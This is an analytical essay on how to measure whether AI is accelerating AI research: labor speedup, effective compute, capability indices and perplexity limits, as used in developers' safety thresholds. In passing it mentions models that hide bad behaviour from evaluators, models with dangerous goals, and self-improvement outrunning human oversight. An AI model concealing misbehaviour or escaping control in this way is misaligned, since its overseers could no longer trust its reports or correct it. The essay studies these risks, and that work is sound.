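# Research labor speedup and overall AI progress speedup as safety thresholds

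## Background: how AI progress is made and why its speed is a safety threshold

AI companies use their own AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, and some have published policies that call for stronger precautions if this makes AI advance much faster. Such a policy might refer to doubling the rate of progress, which can mean either that researchers get twice as much done as they would without AI, or that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, so that one year brings the gains that used to take two. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reworded its policy in April after readers found the text unclear, and specified that it meant the improvement of AI capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). A company could double the output of its researchers long before it doubled the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on other things, above all computing power.

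### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have since published their own. Anthropic describes its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary and limits it to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms AI could cause, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems.

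A framework like this centers on capability thresholds, the levels of capability or effect at which it calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerns AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, the company screens conversations with automatic filters, pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and guards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A weaker model would not need all of these safeguards, and a developer that can see a threshold approaching has time to prepare them.

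A threshold in Anthropic's current policy serves partly as a warning and only partly as a limit on what the company does. Anthropic used to commit to adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it hopes to follow but does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

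Unlike the weapons threshold, which concerns what a user could do with a model, the research threshold concerns how a model affects the work of research teams, including the developer's own. Anthropic's version covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress might disrupt international security, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now the company assesses only AI research, where it thinks AI systems are probably strongest and their abilities are easier to judge.

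Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not do catastrophic harm with the model or a stolen copy. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the chance that the model itself has dangerous goals. Anthropic also commits to an outside review of its risk report if the report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information.

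### Why faster AI research counts as a danger

Faster AI research does no direct harm and could bring AI's benefits sooner, but it raises a safety concern because the process could accelerate itself, with AI systems helping to build better AI systems that in turn do better research. As *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The full version of this process is now called recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic added that it had not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

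The main driver of the loop would be how easily AI can be copied. A company that wants more human researchers has to find and train them, and they work only part of the day. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that a company with an automated researcher could run numerous copies of it at once, around the clock and much faster than people work, for as long as it had the computing power. The supply of research labor would then grow with the number of chips and with each improvement in the AI. They also note that the loop might be weak, because computing power could run short and fitting AI into the way a company works takes time and causes friction. They still think at least some speedup is plausible.

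The loop can also matter before it closes completely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, objected in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. This possibility seems to be the best reason to have a threshold on speed. If a company only asked whether AI could replace all of its researchers, the answer could stay "no" for years because a few tasks still needed a person, even while the research as a whole ran at several times its old pace.

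Faster AI progress matters for safety because it would bring other dangers sooner. When Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research, in October 2024, it explained that rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. In its current policy, Anthropic similarly states that acceleration in AI alone could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Suppose models able to help design new biological weapons are three years away and a good defense against such use takes two years to build, which leaves a year to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed and the defense still takes two years, the models will arrive after eighteen months, six months before the defense is ready.

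AI might also speed up the defense, which could keep the order of events the same or even improve it. Chan and colleagues take this possibility seriously. For instance, AI that is good at forecasting could help predict when and how attackers would strike, and AI tools could help people oversee other AI systems. But Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety research is harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because its results are harder to measure. If a model hides its bad behavior, fewer observed cases could mean that the model is safer or only that it hides them better.

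In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that bears on this disagreement. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. So AI can clearly speed up some safety research. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale. Chan and colleagues would expect a safety problem with a clear score to be easy to accelerate, so the experiment does little to resolve their doubt about problems without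 one.

Institutions are an even harder case. Governments need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and workers who lose their jobs need time to retrain. Faster AI might prompt governments to pay attention earlier, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, but it might also push them into making hasty rules. Some delays are also deliberate. Anthropic gives the example of elections, which can't be held sooner than a constitution allows, however intelligent AI becomes.

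Automated researchers inside an AI company would produce more code, experiments and decisions than people could review, and the people might lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. AI may help, since it can review code and keeps much fuller records than a human researcher does. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that unchecked self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Chan and Huamani (2026) quoted the warning in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

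The warning comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower improvement of AI capabilities so that the work of preventing risks can keep up. In a second essay, in November, Amodei announced a small experiment along these lines. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quoted the promise and attacked it as hopelessly inadequate. The measure acts directly on the feedback loop, which most safeguards do not, but it only delays each turn of the loop by two weeks.

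### The inputs of progress

Whether AI can make AI progress much faster depends on what drives that progress. A company can make a more capable model by using more training compute, the computing power that goes into a model's final training runs. This takes more or better chips, and the money and electricity to run them. A company can also find better algorithms, data and training methods, and the resulting improvement is called software progress. One way to measure software progress separately is to track how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed test score. If it takes half as much this year as last year, the methods have become twice as efficient.

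Software progress has inputs of its own. Research labor is the work of thinking up ideas, writing the code to test them and making sense of the results. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving customers. The whole scheme looks like this:

- **Overall AI progress** comes from
  - more **training compute**, and
  - **software progress**, which comes from
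    - **research labor**, and
    - **experiment compute**.

Experiment compute is in the scheme because researchers usually cannot work out in advance which ideas will succeed, so they have to try them. Chan and colleagues divide the process into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. AI can help at every stage, but chips do most of the work of running experiments. Anthropic similarly observed in June that writing the code and running the experiment now take its staff almost no time, though they still use compute.

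Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new mixture of training data gives a better model. Writing the code for the test used to take a working day, and with an AI assistant it takes an hour. The training run that tests the idea still takes a week. Coding has become about eight times faster, but the time from idea to answer has only fallen from eight days to a little over seven. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Human work can also be the limit. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck once AI began to write most of the code.

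The example slightly overstates the problem, because the researcher could prepare five more tests during the week-long run. But those tests need chips too, and they have to wait if the company's chips are all busy. More labor can also get more out of the same chips. With more time to think, the researcher might drop a weak idea before testing it, catch a bug that would have ruined the run, try the idea on a smaller model first, or rewrite the training code to run faster. It is uncertain how much experiment compute this can save, and the effect of faster research labor on overall AI progress depends heavily on the amount.

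Automated researchers also complicate the scheme because they run on chips themselves. Each copy a company runs may take computing power away from the experiments it is supposed to carry out. Outsiders cannot easily tell how companies divide compute between the two. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they divide their compute among research activities, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes reporting three things to the public, one of which is compute allocation.

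Extra research labor does much less to increase training compute, at least in the short run. A company with ten times as many researchers would not have ten times as many chips, and Anthropic lists chip production and power grid expansion among the things that might hold AI back. Even if AI did all of the research, Anthropic expects that the available compute and how quickly the AI found more efficient methods would determine the pace of progress.

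Two quantities are therefore easy to confuse. The labor speedup is the factor by which AI raises the output of a developer's research staff while experiment compute stays the same. The progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole advance than at a baseline rate. Anyone who writes a threshold, or judges whether a company has crossed one, mainly needs to know how much the two differ. If a tenfold labor speedup made progress eight times faster, it would hardly matter which one a framework used. If it made progress only one and a half times faster, a company could truthfully report that AI progress had not doubled even though AI had raised its research staff's output tenfold.

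## Research labor speedup: what it means and how it has been measured

In April 2026 Anthropic published a survey in which its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, made them about four times as productive. The survey appeared in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that it was unclear what "productive" meant and how much Anthropic believed the number. It could mean that AI help was as good as having every employee work four times faster, or it could describe a far smaller change. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the first possibility, under which Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3.

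### Four meanings of "more productive"

Greenblatt separates four notions of speedup. A serial labor speedup is the factor by which everyone at a company would have to work faster at everything they do, including thinking, writing and meetings, for the company to do as well without AI as it does now with it. A parallel labor speedup is the factor by which the company's staff would have to grow for it to do as well without AI. The new people would have the same range of skills as the current staff and know the company just as well, so nobody would need training. Both concern useful output, and in both cases people without AI could choose different work from what they do now.

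The remaining two notions are easier to measure but less informative. One is how much longer everything the company did last week would have taken without AI. The other is the share of the work that AI does, such as the percentage of code it writes.

Suppose a team of ten researchers works 400 hours in a week, with AI help. They spend 200 hours choosing experiments, interpreting results and holding meetings, and AI makes no difference to this work. They spend 100 hours on code for their experiments, which would have taken 300 hours without AI. They spend the last 100 hours on extras, such as a dashboard and a cleanup of old code. Without AI, the extras would have taken 1,100 hours, so the team would not have done them. The team thinks the extras are about as useful as 100 hours of its ordinary work. AI wrote 90% of the week's code.

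| Notion | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on current work | 200 + 300 + 1,100 = 1,600 hours of work, done in 400 | 4 times |
| Serial labor speedup | 200 + 300 + 100 = 600 hours' worth of useful work, done in 400 | 1.5 times |
| Parallel labor speedup | Staff needed to match a serial speedup of 1.5 | about 1.8 times |
| Share of work done by AI | Lines of code that AI wrote | 90% |

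This team could truthfully report that AI made its work four times faster, but it would gain just as much if everyone worked 1.5 times faster without AI. The difference comes entirely from the extras. Someone might even infer a tenfold speedup from the 90% figure, since people now write only one line in ten.

Anthropic reports an example of such extra work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says they would not have been made otherwise, so they should not be counted as four years of an engineer's normal output.

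### Why extra staff are worth less than faster staff

Ten researchers who work twice as fast get more done than twenty who work at normal speed. Twenty people have to divide up the work and keep each other informed, and two of them may unknowingly try the same idea. Some experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. A faster researcher gets those results sooner, while an additional researcher has to wait for them or start on something less promising.

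People who model AI progress commonly represent this with a parallelization exponent of 0.7:

output gain = (staff multiple)^0.7

Doubling the staff then gives 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times the output, and ten times the staff gives only about five times. To match a staff that works four times faster, a company would need about 7.2 times as many people. The exponent is a rule of thumb, and the penalty for adding people is presumably smaller for work that splits up easily, such as checking thousands of training examples, than for a long chain of experiments that build on each other.

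So if the employees who answered "four times" were imagining a team four times as large, their answer would mean a serial speedup of only about 2.6. Survey respondents probably do not distinguish between the two. METR (2026) asked several hundred technical workers both how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI and how many copies of themselves their team would have had to hire. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies, because splitting up work makes it less efficient, but did not clearly find them.

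### What Anthropic's staff reported

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, includes an earlier, smaller survey. Sixteen employees estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times as much work done. One answer can change the mean of such a small group a lot. If only one person answered 700%, the mean of the other fifteen was about 115%.

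For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that survey answers had a geometric mean of about four times. A geometric mean is distorted less by one huge answer than an ordinary average is. In June the company described a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, whose median answer was also about four. METR describes the Mythos survey as a 130-person poll on Slack, so both figures probably come from the same poll and should not count as separate evidence.

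Anthropic explained in June that people in the March poll were asked to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. This wording excludes most of the extra work that people do only because they have AI. If everyone followed it exactly and answered correctly, the result would be fairly close to a serial labor speedup for the people in the poll.

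But respondents may not have followed this definition. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long the tasks they now do with AI would take by hand. If so, the "four times" is a speedup on current work, as in the first row of the table. The same is probably true of the Opus 4.6 survey, since it asked about "productivity" without specifying a comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower. It still finds it plausible that a large part of its technical staff does its core work several times faster than it could without AI.

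### Code, tasks and agent hours

Companies can also count what people and AI systems produce, which avoids relying on memory and guesswork. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. The amount per person had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives about the same baseline. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level.

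That is more than a fivefold increase in one quarter. Engineers are unlikely to have become five times as useful in three months. Either AI was producing a lot of low-value code, or the filing counted code differently from the June article. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Code per person does not match any of Greenblatt's four notions. It resembles the speedup on current work because it includes code that nobody would have written by hand, but it covers only one of the things researchers do.

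The percentage of code that AI writes fits one of the notions, the share of work done by AI. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Coding would have become five times faster if the total amount of work had stayed the same and people had written the remaining fifth at their old speed, but the total has grown enormously. In another post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of code with very little value.

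Anthropic has since tried to measure AI's share of all its research and development work, not only of code. In September it announced that Claude was leading about a quarter of this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude graded each task on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

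In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90%, and fully autonomous on none. A small improvement could have produced a large rise in the share Claude led if many tasks were just below the cutoff between "collaborates" and "leads", because needing slightly less help with each would move many of them over it at once. Claude also judged its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. Even if the 26% is accurate, calculating a labor speedup would also require knowing how long the tasks would have taken without AI and how much they matter.

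OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of AI agents with the working time of people in its research organization. Until June, the agents' total was smaller, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

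Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the agents do three days' work for every day of work by researchers. The measurement does not support a claim this strong, because in an hour an agent might do a week of a person's work or pursue a bug that does not exist. OpenAI also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months. In more than half of them, a person had to step in at least once.

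OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Experiment counts are closer to what matters than lines of code or hours of running time. But the company's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so OpenAI cannot credit all the extra experiments to AI help. The September report does not estimate a labor speedup, and OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress will probably increase less than these counts.

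### How far to trust people's estimates

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 that gives a good reason to be wary of surveys. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so they were wrong by roughly 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgment is more worrying, because experienced professionals got even the direction of the effect wrong.

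METR drew on this experience in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the level of risk. The small sample was one problem, but METR's main concern was another question, about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible would have given the same answer as someone who gave it a 45% chance.

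The wording might also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a more dangerous level, and put the question in a table about capabilities it did not expect to see. Five people at first gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up in the same way with people who gave reassuring answers. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

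These problems mostly make AI look less capable, while the 2025 trial suggests that people overestimate how much it speeds them up. The same survey could therefore have understated the chance that AI could replace a researcher and overstated how much AI helped researchers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field of research.

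METR began a new randomized trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. The 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Such tasks would have shown the largest gains. Some people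 also ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, which made it unclear how to count the time they spent on a task.

METR therefore went back to surveys, with more careful questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about the speed of their work separately from its value, so that extra work of little value would be less likely to inflate the estimates. The median reported speedup was 3 times. For value, the medians on three differently worded questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

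People may report larger gains in speed than in value because they use AI for many low-value tasks. If Anthropic's employees were also thinking of speed, their "four times" would be closer to METR's results than it looks. But the value figures might be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also biased, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed outside its own networks responded.

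Greenblatt estimated that Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's serial labor by about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. With the exponent of 0.7, Anthropic would get the same 1.55 times speedup by not quite doubling its staff. Greenblatt called the estimate a low-confidence guess, but believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR's survey results for value make the estimate plausible, although most respondents worked elsewhere and none of the questions was specifically about Mythos. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, a serial speedup between about 1.5 and 2.5 seems more likely to me than one of 4, but nobody has measured it directly.

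Better surveys could narrow this range. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more soberly than employees. Greenblatt would prefer to ask employees who fully understand the different notions of speedup, even if they don't represent the company as a whole. This seems sensible because the question is easy to misread, and a few careful answers may be more useful than many quick ones.

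METR has also tried an experiment in which every participant had AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, run as fast as possible. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

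Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the work best suited to AI. But the 1.8 figure compares one AI model with another, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task is also of a kind that AI is unusually good at. On a similar problem, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made code for training a small model run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Most research has no measure like running time that immediately shows whether an idea has worked.

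## Overall progress speedup: what is counted as progress

AI progress has no obvious unit, unlike research labor, which can be measured in hours of work. A claim that AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast depends on the choice of unit, baseline rate and measurement period, and each choice can change the answer a lot.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that progress on this index sped up by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Progress on this measure sped up by only 40%, in October 2024.

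The measured speedup depends just as much on the baseline. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, first came out in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A gain of 20 points in a year would be more than three times as fast as the older trend but only 1.4 times as fast as the newer one.

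Anthropic measures the doubling in its policy against a time before AI contributed much to research. Progress has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without that help, and also twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations. A fixed baseline like this catches gradual acceleration. If progress got 40% faster every year, no year would be twice as fast as the one before, but after two years progress would be almost twice as fast as it was originally. However, nobody can observe how fast AI would advance today without AI's help, so the baseline has to be either old or hypothetical.

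### Effective compute and the arithmetic of doubling

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress by multiplying a model's training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a company trains this year's model with three times as much compute as last year's, and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, the new model has nine times the effective compute.

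Suppose that is a normal year. A year at double speed should bring as much progress as two normal years, which means 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute. It is tempting to double the nine and answer 18, but these gains multiply from year to year. Anthropic uses the same numbers to explain its policy. For quantities that multiply, the speedup is a ratio of logarithms:

speedup = log(growth this year) / log(growth in a normal year)

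Growth of 81 times is a speedup of 2, while growth of 18 times is a speedup of only about 1.3. A company that mistook 18-fold growth for a speedup of 2 would issue a warning far too early.

Squaring also magnifies errors in the baseline. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy estimated that in an average year between 2018 and 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold, algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run added a further threefold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold growth in effective compute, so Anthropic put a doubled rate of progress at 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. But the threefold gain was an informal estimate. If the true figure was two, effective compute grew about 24-fold in a normal year, and a doubled rate would be only about 550-fold.

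Effective compute covers both main sources of progress, but it does not directly measure what a model can do. The exchange rate between better methods and more compute also varies from task to task. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, said that a single improvement in prompting or fine-tuning can often help in one area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase. Outsiders can roughly estimate training compute from a company's chips and spending, but efficiency is much harder to estimate because companies keep their best methods secret.

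### Software progress alone

A company could instead leave out training compute and measure only how much faster its software progress has become. Davidson guessed that software progress had driven about half of all AI progress in the previous five years. If software progress became ten times faster, one year would bring ten years of gains at the earlier rate. Ten years of gains at the rate Epoch AI had estimated would make training algorithms 10,000 times as efficient.

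When software progress speeds up but training compute keeps growing at its old pace, overall progress speeds up by less than software progress does. In the normal year above, training compute and efficiency each grew threefold. If software progress doubles in speed, efficiency grows ninefold in a year, but training compute still only triples. Effective compute therefore grows 27 times, as much as it used to grow in a year and a half, so overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. Software progress would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double without faster growth in training compute.

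The gap between software progress and total progress can be even wider. If the company could not increase its training compute, doubling software progress would multiply its effective compute by nine in a year, as normal. Research would be much faster, but capabilities would advance no faster than before. Software progress therefore better reflects AI's effect on research, while total progress determines how soon dangerous capabilities arrive.

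Outsiders can only estimate software progress indirectly. Epoch AI uses the trend in capabilities and data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. This method is reasonable for many models over several years, but much less useful for one company over a few months, because a handful of models provides little data.

### The slope of a capability index

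An index such as the ECI is based on what models can do, so it includes gains from any source that improves test scores. On such an index, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. The yearly gain doesn't need to be squared, because the index has risen in roughly a straight line while effective compute has grown exponentially. For its comparisons, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon to get a similar straight line. Without the logarithm, a horizon that doubled every six months would gain more hours each year than the year before, so steady progress would look like acceleration.

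Even if scores rise in a straight line, ten points near the top of the scale might be a much bigger or smaller practical advance than ten points lower down. If so, comparing slopes from different years can mislead even when all the scores are right. Benchmarks also tend to test tasks with clear answers, and a model could improve faster on those than on the messier parts of research.

Outsiders can check the ECI for released models, since Epoch AI publishes its data. Anthropic's version, the AECI, is harder to check because it includes results from internal benchmarks. Anthropic published only a plot when it introduced the AECI with Mythos Preview, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses scores read off that plot.

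METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even with good data, the result depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it treated the benchmarks.

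### Perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure of progress, based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, and a lower loss is better. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.

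OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

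*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. But AI capabilities did not necessarily start to improve seven times as fast. The loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to post-training and reasoning models. The earlier rate was low partly because the loss did not reflect most of that progress.

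Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures below compare four OpenAI models and come from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

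| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the index by 10 points. Going from GPT-4o to o3 lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the index by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was therefore a far bigger advance than o3 if progress is measured by loss, but a smaller one if it is measured by the index. Three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

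In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, as measured by perplexity, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the leading companies are similar, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan expects them to turn to reinforcement learning and warns that this may be more dangerous.

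Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's or Anthropic's numbers, because each company tests its models on its own private code. This also means that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels. This seems fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Ivanov also found that it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture.

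Cheating would be harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick immediately, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. It also may not always be clear what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, preferably with limits on algorithmic progress as well. Without the limits on algorithmic progress, a company could develop better methods while the perplexity limit held and then advance very quickly once it rose.

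### Time between model generations

Release dates are the easiest measure of progress for outsiders to check. If a company used to release a new generation every twelve months and now does so every six, it seems to be moving twice as fast. The interval is also somewhat useful in practice because it shows how long safety teams and governments have between models.

But a generation has no fixed size. Companies choose the names and the release dates, and they can use a model internally for months before releasing it. A company could also double its release rate by splitting each big improvement into two small ones.

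Faster software progress might also change how large a step each generation is. Davidson considers a company whose better methods promise a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute from a three-month training run. If it trained for only one month, the gain would be three times smaller but still more than 3,000-fold, so it would be sensible to train for less time and start on the next model sooner. The interval between generations would then fall by much more than the size of each step, and someone counting generations would see part of the acceleration but could not tell how large it was.

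### A jump or a faster rate

Whatever the unit, a one-time jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month. One company makes a discovery that adds six points at once and then returns to one point a month. Another company permanently doubles its rate to two points a month. The table shows how many points each company has gained and how this compares with the old trend.

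| Time since the change | Old trend | One-time jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 9 (3 times) | 6 (2 times) |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 (2 times) | 12 (2 times) |
| 1 year | 12 | 18 (1.5 times) | 24 (2 times) |
| 2 years | 24 | 30 (1.25 times) | 48 (2 times) |

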